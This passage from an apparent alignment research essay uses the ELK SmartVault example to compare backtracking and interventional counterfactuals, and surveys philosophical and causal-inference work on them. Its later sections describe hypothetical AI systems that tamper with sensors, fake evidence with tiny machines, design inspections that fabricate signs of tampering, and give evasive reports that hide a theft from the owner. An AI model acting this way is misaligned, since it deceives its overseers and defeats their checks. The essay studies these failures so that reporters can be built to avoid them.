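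The result guarantees that a larger scope still gives an answer, but not that the answer is good. Adding S to a scope that contained only N raises the probability on the night of the theft from 0 to 0.803. A designer might start with W, find that no inspection is feasible, and add variables until one is. If the next variable is S, the designer will stop there with an evasive answer. The result also doesn't help us choose between N alone and S alone, since neither scope contains the other.

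A scope can also protect less than it seems to. In the census example, one scope allowed only the background variable for education to change. Of the imagined cases where the prediction became "yes", an average of 99.6 per cent involved more education than before, but 77 per cent also involved longer working hours and 63 per cent a different occupation. Education influences hours and occupation, so they changed even though their own background variables did not. Similarly, if we leave W out of the scope, there is still a would-be thief on the imagined night, but she may stay at home.

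### Rules that backtrack first

Other rules keep the laws of the model intact wherever possible and let the past change instead. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston proposed one such rule in 2005. Fisher (2016) explains it and tries to improve it in *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows*.

Hiddleston considers only alternatives that obey every law of the model and make the antecedent true. He calls a variable a causal break if its value changes even though the causes that favoured its actual value have not. A variable is intact if neither its value nor those causes have changed. He selects the alternatives with minimal breaks, meaning that no other alternative has only some of the same breaks. These alternatives must also keep the variables that the antecedent does not affect intact as far as possible. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the alternatives that pass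 both tests.

Suppose Ben bets on tails and the coin lands heads. Intuitively, he would have won if he had bet on heads. The only break we need is in Ben's bet, and the toss and its outcome stay the same because his choice doesn't make either side more likely. Fisher argues that Lewis's theory does not give this answer.

The rule works less well in the vault case. If the office schedules every inspection, the only way to get one without breaking a law is to change the schedule. The thief then stays at home, and the answer is evasive. The same thing happens in Bennett's story about D'Arcy and Elizabeth. Fisher includes as a law that D'Arcy never asks for a favour after a quarrel, and Hiddleston's rule then implies that if he had asked, Elizabeth would have granted it.

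If there are also spot checks, one minimal alternative has a break in N and another has a break in S. On the night of the theft, the inspector finds an empty pedestal in one and the diamond in the other, so neither "he would have found the diamond" nor "he would have found the pedestal empty" is true. On the night of the fever, he finds the diamond in both. A reporter that answered "you might have found either" on the first night and "you would have found the diamond" on the second would therefore reveal the theft. This holds even if spot checks are extremely rare, because the rule ignores how probable each break is.

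Another problem arises when the antecedent contradicts the laws. If the laws include the rule that the office schedules every inspection, no alternative that obeys them contains an inspection with a blank schedule. A counterfactual about such an inspection is then true whatever its consequent, because there is no alternative in which the consequent could fail. "You would have found the diamond" and "you would have found an empty pedestal" both count as true, so a reporter that only has to be truthful could say either.

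To handle such questions properly, Fisher proposes a rule that follows Hiddleston's if the laws allow the antecedent and otherwise breaks the laws as little as possible. But "as little as possible" is hard to define. In one example, a hydrogen bomb sits between two straw huts, neither of which could survive the blast. If the bomb exploded but the first hut miraculously stayed up, Fisher thinks the second would still be destroyed. Dropping as few laws as possible gives this result if there is one law for each hut, but if a single law covers both, dropping it leaves the fate of the second hut open. The answer then depends on how we write the laws down. Fisher therefore tries removing causal links first and then keeping as much as possible of what the original laws implied, but he finds that this version can remove too much and needs refining.

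In the vault case, Fisher's rule still gives an evasive answer to the owner's plain question, because the laws allow a scheduled inspection and so the rule backtracks. If the owner adds "with the schedule blank", the rule has to cut the link between the schedule and the inspection. The thief then comes as she did, and the probabilities are 0 and 1. The rule therefore helps an owner who already knows what to exclude.

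Fisher gives an example of a speaker who does know. A physicist who has just detected a photon remarks that if it had arrived a moment earlier, it would have made her career. A colleague replies that the photon would then have been fired earlier. He has misunderstood her, because she was imagining a photon that travelled faster than light. She can correct him by adding "if it had been fired when it actually was".

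If we reversed Fisher's order, so that the rule intervened first and backtracked only if intervening failed, it would never backtrack, because we can always intervene by overwriting an equation.

### Backtracking when the data run out

The rules that intervene assume that we can predict what would happen if an inspector appeared when a visit was unlikely. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained on data may be unable to do this reliably. In the paper's example, a bus brakes hard, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. If we intervene to keep Tom standing, the bus still brakes hard. But the data probably contain nobody who stood still through such braking, so the model has no good basis for predicting what would have happened next. Hao and colleagues would instead imagine that the bus had slowed gradually.

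They express this as an optimization problem. Let A be the variable in the antecedent and a\* the value we want it to have. Write an(A) for the actual values of A and all its direct and indirect causes, and an(A)\* for their values in the imagined world. We then choose an(A)\* to

minimize D(an(A), an(A)\*) subject to A = a\* and g(an(A)\*) > ε.

D adds up how far the variables have moved, measured on a common scale. The function g measures naturalness by scoring how typical each value is, given the variable's direct causes, and taking the score of the least typical one. Finally, we intervene on A and on any causes whose values have changed. If setting A alone passes the threshold ε, none of the causes change, and the result is an ordinary intervention.

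For simplicity, we can measure naturalness in the vault example as probability. On a night with a blank schedule, the probability of an inspection is 0.05. If ε is below 0.05, an inspector may turn up although the schedule is blank, and the probability of finding the diamond is 0 on one night and 1 on the other. If ε is between 0.05 and 0.2, an unscheduled inspection is too unnatural, so the rule requires an entry in the schedule, and the probability is 1 on both nights. If ε is 0.2 or higher, there is no solution. The facts of the night are the same in all three cases. If the office schedules every inspection, even the smallest positive ε gives the evasive answer.

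Historians reason similarly when they ask how an event might have gone differently. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, historians follow a "minimal rewrite rule", making the smallest changes to the actual world that would have led to the antecedent. Reiss adds that they should consider only background conditions that were likely. Someone who reasoned about the vault this way would probably conclude that an inspection would have come about through the schedule.

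Hao and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known equations. In one test, one variable influenced a second, and both influenced a third. When they changed the second variable and predicted the third, the average error was 0.297 with ordinary interventions and 0.114 with their method. On pictures of handwritten digits, a stricter threshold reduced the error further. On pictures of teapots, the improvement was largest where the variables depended strongly on each other. For one property, the error fell from 0.100 to 0.058 with strong dependence, but only from 0.025 to 0.024 with weak dependence.

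The method is more accurate partly because it replaces a hard question with one that the data can answer, so these results don't show that it answers the original question more accurately. In the artificial data, the researchers compared each prediction with the truth about the scenario the method had generated, and they scored only cases where a sufficiently natural scenario existed. In the vault, a predictor can correctly predict with great confidence that the diamonds are safe on nights with a scheduled inspection, but this does not help the owner.

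Hao and colleagues acknowledge that interventional answers, when correct, reveal causes and the effects of actions better than their own method does. They object only to relying on answers that a model can't support. This concern is reasonable for the owner too, since his predictor's interventional answer may be wrong if its training data included no unannounced inspections. But it would be better for the reporter to answer "I don't know" than to describe a different night without telling him.

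To use the method, a designer needs data and a map of which variables cause which, but not the equations. Hao and colleagues prove that the data then determine the answer if each variable depends smoothly on its own background variable and always rises, or always falls, with it. The designer still has to choose ε, and in the vault case the answer can depend entirely on this choice.

### Causes that also reach the thief

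The table gives the probability of finding the diamond, first on the night of the theft and then on the night of the fever. "Either" means the rule leaves the answer open.

| Rule | What stays fixed | With spot checks | Without spot checks | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Everything the inspection does not affect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Which variable is the inspection, and what it affects |
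| Time cut at half past ten | Everything settled by then | 0, 1 | No answer | When each thing was settled |
| Time cut at nine in the morning | The thief's health | 0.803, 1 | 1, 1 | The same, and a kernel |
| Fixed variables | The schedule and the would-be thief | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | What the thief responds to, and which worlds are closest |
| Scope: only spot checks | The schedule and the would-be thief | 0, 1 | No answer | The equations, and what the thief responds to |
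| Scope: only the schedule | Spot checks and the would-be thief | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | The equations |
| Hiddleston's rule | The laws, and as many values as possible | Either, 1 | 1, 1 | The laws and causal links |
| Fisher's rule | The same, unless the antecedent breaks a law | Either, 1 | 1, 1 | The laws and causal links |
| Natural counterfactuals, ε below 0.05 | The schedule, if the result is natural enough | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Causal links, data and ε |
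| Natural counterfactuals, ε from 0.05 to below 0.2 | The would-be thief | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Causal links, data and ε |

The answer is evasive when a rule lets the schedule change and the thief learns of the change. The schedule causes the inspection but also influences the theft, whereas a spot check leads to an inspection without warning her. This suggests that a rule should forbid changes to any cause of the inspection that also influences the fact in question independently of the inspection.

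The reason is simple. Let F(u) be the fact under the actual background u, and let F₁(u) be what it would be if we set the inspection to 1 by hand. Suppose an imagined background u′ brings about an inspection and differs from u only in variables that influence the fact through the inspection alone. Apart from the inspection, everything that the fact depends on is then the same in both backgrounds, so

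F(u′) = F₁(u).

The backtracking answer is therefore the same as the interventional one. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives a more general version of this condition, in which every route from the permitted changes to the outcome must pass through the variables we would intervene on.

The exception for the inspection itself covers a thief who runs away when she sees an inspector, because her running away is a real effect of the inspection.

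Whether a cause is safe to change also depends on the question. If the owner asks whether an inspector would have found a leak in the roof, we can let the schedule change freely, because it doesn't affect the roof. We can't do this when the question is about the diamond, because the schedule can affect it.

The would-be thief is not a cause of the inspection, so the principle does not protect W, and a kernel may still redraw W. To get exact answers, we should also keep every background variable that doesn't need to change.

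A reporter that is unsure about W needs a further safeguard. Suppose the duty manager hears rumours, so spot checks are twice as common on nights with a would-be thief, and the kernel reflects this. A reporter that puts the chance of a would-be thief at 10 per cent will raise it to about 18 per cent merely because we asked it to imagine a spot check. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* excludes such cases by also requiring that the imagined value carry no extra information about how the outcome would respond to it. In the vault, we can meet this second condition by making the probability of an imagined spot check the same whether or not there is a would-be thief.

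The designer's hardest task is to find out which causes of an inspection also affect the thief. Suppose the spot-check team always parks outside at nine, and she has learned to recognize the car. Spot checks now warn her too, and letting only N change gives 1 on both nights. The principle then forbids changing either N or S, which leaves no ordinary way for an inspection to happen.

The switches that von Kügelgen and colleagues add to their models solve this problem. The switch for the inspection influences the theft only through the inspector's presence, so the principle always permits us to change the switch, even if the thief can find out about every real inspection in advance.

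## Where is a ban on backtracking wrong or insufficient?

A switch for the inspection lets the owner find out what was on his pedestal even if the thief foresees every real inspection. But some people ask counterfactual questions to learn how an event would have come about, and holding the past fixed prevents us from answering them.

Suppose the vault door keeps a log of every time it opens. Last night's page is blank, and a technician wonders whether he can trust it. He asks, "Had the log shown an entry at ten, what would have happened earlier?" On the interventional reading, we add an entry to the log and leave the door and the thief as they were. The earlier events would then be the same as they actually were, just as they would be if we had torn out the page instead.

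If we backtrack, we ask who could have produced the entry. If the thief always erases her entries, an entry would mean that a cleaner had opened the door, and the technician learns that a blank page doesn't show that the thief stayed away. If she never erases them, an entry might mean that she had come in, so a blank page is evidence that she didn't.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommended backtracking for this kind of diagnosis. Liu and colleagues add two other uses, explaining past events and some analyses of fairness.

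Diagnosis involves more than backtracking. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) counts a component as the root cause of a fault if it behaves abnormally while its direct causes are normal, and if correcting it would have prevented the fault. The second condition concerns the effects of a correction, so the interventional reading suits it. The technician may need the backtracking reading to work out what a blank page means, and then the interventional reading to decide which part to replace.

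### How historians change the past

Historians often ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently. In *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Reiss (2009) traces the method to the sociologist Max Weber, who proposed imagining that an event had not happened and asking whether we would still expect the outcome. Reiss reports that nearly all the historical counterfactuals he has examined backtrack, and discusses three cases in detail.

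The first example is the sea battle of Salamis in 480 BC, where the Greeks defeated a larger Persian fleet. Victor Davis Hanson argues that Western civilization would not have become dominant if the Greeks had lost. He considers what would have made a defeat likely, such as a different Greek leader or a Persian fleet that saw through the Greeks' trick, instead of simply replacing the victory with a defeat.

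In the second case, Yuen Foong Khong asks whether history would have gone better if Britain had stood up to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Neville Chamberlain believed so strongly in appeasement that Khong cannot imagine him standing up to Hitler with nothing else changed. Khong therefore imagines a different prime minister, and finds three plausible candidates, including Winston Churchill.

The third case is the claim that the Soviet Union would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein refuse to evaluate this claim because they would have to rewrite too much history to make Kennedy more resolute. He had no reason to suspect that missiles were coming, and the elections were still months away.

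According to Reiss, backtracking is a problem only when the earlier change can affect the outcome without going through the event in question. If Churchill had been prime minister, Britain would probably have had a stronger army by 1938, and that could have affected the war whatever Britain said at Munich. We might then credit a firm stance at Munich with an effect of the stronger army.

This has the same structure as the vault example. The prime minister corresponds to the schedule, the stance at Munich to the inspection, and the war to the theft. Reiss's condition is also the principle we used to decide which causes of an inspection are safe to change. Some historical examples satisfy it. *Backtracking Analysis and Causal Ascription of Singular Historicals* (2020) mentions the confusing ballot paper that may have made Al Gore lose the US presidential election in 2000. We can imagine that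 a different official designed a clearer one, because changing the designer would hardly have affected the votes in any other way.

Reiss nevertheless defends the historians, because they often want to know what made a difference, which need not be what caused the outcome. If Britain could have stood firm only by rearming first, someone judging the policy doesn't need to know whether the weapons or the diplomacy would have deterred Hitler. Similarly, an owner deciding whether to pay for scheduled inspections may not need to know whether the visits or the schedule keeps the thief away.

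Some analyse historical causes differently. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (2025) discusses an interventionist framework, in which causal claims about history are claims about how some variables depend on others. But even if historians should backtrack less than they do, a reporter that could never backtrack couldn't say how a defeat at Salamis might have come about.

### Recognising the question

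Somebody who asks what would have happened before the antecedent, as the technician did, probably wants a backtracking answer, because the interventional answer is almost always "the same as what did happen". Lewis's phrase "would have to have" is another clue that a question calls for backtracking. Neither clue helps with Khong's question about Munich, which asks about later events without that phrase.

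A more useful test is whether the speaker would still want an answer if they already knew what had happened. Khong knows how the war began, and he asks anyway. The technician could watch a perfect film of last night and still wonder what an entry in the log would have meant. But if the owner could see his pedestal, he would have no reason to ask what an inspector would have found on it. He is using the counterfactual to learn an actual fact, so the answer has to depend on that fact.

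An owner who knows about the theft might still ask, "Would I have found the diamond if I had inspected?" He is probably asking whether he should have scheduled an inspection, so "the thief would have stayed at home" is a helpful reply. The same question can therefore mean different things before and after he learns of the theft. A reporter given only the question can't tell which meaning he intends, so it should ask him.

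Lebow and Stein's response to the claim about Kennedy would be a poor model for the reporter. A historian who followed them would reject the owner's question if the office had no reason to send anyone last night. The grounds for rejecting the question get stronger as an inspection becomes less likely, and the thief comes on the nights when an inspection is unlikely.

### An inspector unlike any in the data

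Even when it is right to hold the past fixed, an intervention can create a situation that the model's data don't cover, as Hao and colleagues pointed out. In the model with spot checks, an inspector arrives with the schedule blank on 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent of nights. There is a would-be thief on only a tenth of these, or about three nights in two years. If the office schedules every inspection, no such nights occur.

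In that case, every inspector in the records found a diamond. The predictor may have learned about inspectors and about empty pedestals, but it has never had to predict what an inspector finds at an empty pedestal. If we impose an inspector on the night of the theft, a predictor that generalizes badly might add a diamond because past inspectors always found one. The owner then gets the evasive answer even though the question didn't allow the past to change.

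*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* reduces this risk in its own field by choosing a component's corrected value from the values it usually takes given its causes, since people would naturally adjust it that way. On nights with a blank schedule, that method would send an inspector to the vault 5 per cent of the time if there are spot checks, and never if there are none. So the method avoids unfamiliar situations partly by excluding questions about them.

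Christiano and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they need to ask a model how a person would answer some question next week if the model took certain actions first. They are unsure whether this is reasonable to ask, and find it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities anyway. The SmartVault's predictor already forecasts the results of many plans that the vault never carries out. That may make it good at predicting what would happen if a door were locked or a shutter closed, but it is weaker evidence that it can do the same for unexpected visitors.

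Random inspections would supply the missing examples, and until there are enough of them the reporter can attach a warning to its answer.

### A thief who forecasts inspections

Suppose the thief learns about inspections from a program instead of from a friend. At nine each evening, it forecasts whether there will be one, using all the information it can gather about the owner and his staff. It is right on 99 nights out of 100, whether or not there is an inspection. Last night it forecast no inspection, and she came.

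If we hold the past fixed and put the owner in the doorway at midnight, he finds an empty pedestal, but the forecast was then wrong. If we instead look at nights when there was an inspection and somebody wanted to rob the vault, the program had forecast the inspection on 99 per cent of them, and on those nights the diamond was safe. As the program improves, this figure approaches 100 per cent and the answer depends less on what happened last night.

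Philosophers know this conflict from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), a person receives the contents of box 1 whatever they do, and may also take box 2, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in box 1 if and only if it predicted that the person would leave box 2. People who take both boxes almost always find box 1 empty. Yet the prediction was made before they chose, so taking box 2 seems to add the small sum without changing what is in box 1.

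*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the disagreement in terms of closest worlds. People who recommend taking one box think that in the closest world where a one-boxer takes both, the predictor foresaw it. People who recommend taking both think that in the closest world where a two-boxer takes only one, the predictor made a mistake. The ban on backtracking commits the owner to the second view.

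*Two-boxing is irrational* points out that if we always read counterfactuals without backtracking, one of these is false: "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to take both, the predictor would have predicted it". This holds even if the predictor has never made a mistake and never will. The paper doubts that English works this way. It does sound odd to say that a program that never fails would have failed if the owner had gone to the vault.

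A ban also faces a practical objection. The thief's program succeeds because it picks up on whatever makes the owner go out, such as a nervous evening or a call from his insurer. To get an inspection that the program missed, we have to imagine the owner leaving home for no detectable reason. If the program has never failed, the predictor has no example of such a night.

On the other side, a good forecasting record only summarizes the nights that happened. Once a forecast is made at nine, nothing the owner does at midnight can change what the thief's screen showed. Holding the forecast fixed also has precedent. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) notes that the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, also holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player looks for a better one.

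The owner is also in an easier position than someone facing the two boxes. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, describes the common view that the right choice depends on whether the prediction would have been different if the person had chosen differently. John Martin Fischer replied that people can accept that it would have been different and still take both boxes, and Carlson argues that this reply fails. Whoever is right, their dispute is about how to choose, and the owner has no choice to make about last night. He can agree that the program would probably have foreseen a real visit and still ask what was on the pedestal, given the forecast it actually made.

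If he is planning next month's inspections, he should let the forecast vary, because a program this good will predict most of them. But for the question about last night, I think the false forecast is a minor drawback. It makes one imagined night unusual, but with a correct forecast, the answer would hide nearly every theft.

### The inspector on the road

A ban on backtracking holds fixed only what the inspection doesn't affect, and an inspection may have effects well before the inspector arrives.

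Suppose the owner lives 40 minutes from the vault, and the thief has posted a lookout on the only road. The thief enters at 10.00, takes the diamond at 10.10 and is gone by 10.20. The owner asks what he would have found at 10.30. The schedule is blank, and we keep it blank when answering him.

| Moment of the cut | What the inspector does | Night of the theft | Night of the fever |
|---|---|---|---|
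| 9.45 | Leaves home at 9.50 and passes the lookout at 9.55 | Diamond | Diamond |
| 10.29 | Appears at the door at 10.30 | Empty pedestal | Diamond |

With the early cut, the lookout telephones the thief at 9.55, and she turns back before she reaches the vault. The owner arrives 35 minutes later and finds his diamond, as he would have on the night of the fever. This answer is evasive even though it changes nothing before the cut, because the thief is kept away by the owner's journey, which is part of the inspection.

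The late cut gives the right answer, but it requires a man who was at home, 40 minutes away, to appear at a door a minute later. That would take a much larger miracle than a few neurons firing, so Lewis would allow a transition period, which here is long enough to save the diamond.

We can state the condition exactly. Let a be the time of the imagined inspection, r the time it takes to get there, and e the time at which the fact in question is settled. An ordinary journey leaves the fact alone if

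a − r ≥ e

For an inspection at 10.30, a − r is 9.50, which is before the theft at 10.10. For an inspection at midnight, a − r is 11.20, so the owner can set off in the usual way and still find the pedestal as the thief left it. He can therefore often avoid the problem by asking about a later hour. This works for a missing diamond, which stays missing, but not for a question like whether anyone was in the vault at 10.15. He also has to guess when a theft might have happened.

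Otherwise, we need an additional rule about the inspector's journey. We could suppose that the inspector starts just round the last corner, out of the lookout's sight, or we could hold fixed that the lookout saw nothing. The second option goes further than forbidding backtracking because it overrides an effect of the inspection.

Timing matters more with the forecasting program, because it can respond to plans as well as cars. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) says it is crucial in Newcomb's problem that people have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. If we imagine the owner deciding at half past eight to inspect, the program may detect that decision at nine. The thief's absence would then be an effect of the owner's decision, so even a strict interventional reading would include it.

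### A sensor that the AI would have found

The same difficulty can arise after the inspector, or a camera, is in place. We saw that a model may go wrong about an imagined sensor because it knows the sensor doesn't exist. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Paul Christiano also worries that an AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. Such an AI would have found the imagined sensor too if it had existed, and Christiano says it may then be "correct" for the model to report the tampered reading.

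We can write this as a small causal model. Let K be 1 if the sensor exists, M be 1 if the AI tampers with it, D be 1 if the diamond is there, and R be 1 if the sensor shows a diamond:

M := K

R := 1 if M = 1, and R := D otherwise

There was no sensor last night, so K and M were both 0. If we intervene to set K to 1, M becomes 1, and the sensor shows a diamond whatever the value of D. The interventional answer is therefore just as evasive as the backtracking answer was about the thief. Banning backtracking can't help, because the sensor causes the tampering.

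We could hold M at 0 and ask what the sensor would have shown if it had existed and nobody had tampered with it. Then R equals D, which is what the owner wants. A late cut has the same result if it leaves the AI too little time to find the sensor. But both repairs assume that the AI would interfere with the sensor itself. Christiano also imagines an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would imitate the sound of the shell and quickly produce a yolk. A sensor installed a second ago would still record this imitation, even if nobody had tampered with it.

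Letting an AI design the inspection is also unsafe, because it could propose one that would create signs of tampering in any room, even an untouched one. Christiano considers judging a room by how few steps it takes to make something look wrong, in the hope that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking signs of it. Suppose that exposing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, but exposing 1,100 takes 100, and faking the evidence from scratch may be quicker than that. The heavily tampered room would therefore look safer than the lightly tampered one.

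### Asking why the picture looks as it does

We could return to asking whether the camera shows a diamond for the normal reason, instead of repairing the imagined inspection. In their appendix on narrow elicitation, Christiano and colleagues say they really want to understand the causal history behind the picture. Narrow elicitation means getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for somebody who knows what is going on.

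Their example is a future in which humans look safe on camera. People who see this picture have a simple story in mind, in which the AI met the humans' needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. Other histories could produce the same picture. The data might not come from the camera, the camera might be pointing at a film, or the people in view might be actors or automata. In each case, things look normal only because somebody worked to make them look that way. The reporter doesn't have to describe that work. It could even say the picture arose by chance, so long as it doesn't say the simple story is true.

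For the vault, the question becomes "Why does the camera show a diamond?" On the night of the fever, the answer is that a diamond is sitting in front of a working camera. On the night of the theft, the answer is that somebody is playing an old recording. The answers differ without anyone having to decide how an inspection would have come about, when the inspector would have left home, or whether the thief would have foreseen him. The tiny machines no longer help the AI either, because they are why the room looks as it does.

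A causal history can also reveal what no inspector could find. Suppose somebody replaces the diamond with a perfect copy. An inspector would find a diamond, and people might argue about whether it counts as the same one. Christiano and colleagues discuss a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch, and suggest tracing such an object's history until it reaches something unambiguous, such as a strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The copied diamond's history would lead back to whoever made it, rather than to the day the owner put his diamond on the pedestal.

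However, counterfactuals are hard to keep out of explanations. To check whether the camera shows a diamond because there is one, we would naturally ask what it would have shown if the diamond had been missing. On the night of the fever, if we remove the diamond by intervention, the camera shows a bare pedestal, and the explanation passes the test. But if we backtrack, the diamond would have been missing only because the thief had taken it and played her recording. The camera would still have shown a diamond, so a true explanation fails the test.

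Intervening isn't always enough either. Suppose the thief had rigged the camera to switch to a recording as soon as the pedestal was empty, but fell ill before the theft. The picture still comes from the real diamond, but it would have looked the same if the diamond were gone. Reiss finds the same problem in the historians' method. If the Athenians could have escaped to Sicily and flourished there, the victory at Salamis would have made no difference to the rise of the West, even though the victory did lead to that rise. The definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* can deal with the rigged camera because it lets us hold fixed that the recording is not playing, and in that case the camera would have shown a bare pedestal if the diamond were gone.

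The question about the picture also differs slightly from the question about the diamond. If the thief starts her recording at 9.58 and takes the diamond at 10.10, the picture has an abnormal cause for twelve minutes while the diamond is still there, which would raise a false alarm, though a welcome one. A more serious problem is that the camera's history doesn't cover anything the camera isn't meant to show, such as a second diamond in a drawer.

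Christiano and colleagues also accept that narrow elicitation can't separate noise from a clever plan that works in ways people don't understand, though it can separate the ordinary story from everything else. If Bob picks the number seven at random, they would accept "randomness" as the explanation even if tiny machines in his brain had influenced the choice. But if he says that Paris is the capital of France because a machine is controlling his neurons, it would be plainly wrong to explain his answer by saying that he learned it at school. Suppose the owner picks one of ten couriers at random to take the diamond for cleaning, and an AI has nudged his choice towards the dishonest one. "He picked at random" would be an acceptable answer, and the camera would accurately show the courier leaving with the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation separately, by using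 the fact that it is rare unless somebody selects actions very carefully.

### Would the owner agree with the answer?

Even if we keep the inspection counterfactual, we might tolerate some ambiguity in it. Christiano and colleagues ask only that a reporter not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. In an online discussion of their report, a defender of this approach said that if some way of revealing the facts would lead a person to agree with the AI, and that agreement is defensible, then the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad and we can accept it.

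The backtracking answer seems to meet this standard on the night of the theft. Suppose we tell the owner that inspections are scheduled in advance, and that the thief always checks the schedule and stays at home if she sees an entry. If we then ask what he would have found if he had looked at midnight, he may well say "the diamond" and cite her habits as the reason. If we first told him that she took the diamond at ten, he would say "an empty pedestal". An answer meets the standard if at least one way of revealing the facts leads to agreement, so an answer that conceals the theft can meet it.

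The critic in that discussion objected that there is no single state of knowing all the facts, because different ways of informing people can lead them to different judgements, and also warned that an AI's plans may be pushed towards the limits of human judgement. The SmartVault shows how this could happen, because it carries out whichever plan people rate best. If a plan that ends in theft can get the answer "you would have found the diamond", people may rate it as highly as a plan that protects the diamond. A wider search is more likely to find such a plan.

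We could instead require that the owner would agree however we revealed the facts, as long as we left out nothing relevant. "You would have found the diamond" then fails on the night of the theft, because he rejects it if he hears about the theft first. But "you would have found an empty pedestal" may also fail if he hears about the schedule first and is still thinking about it. He should accept "she took the diamond at ten, though a scheduled inspection would have kept her away" whichever fact he hears first.
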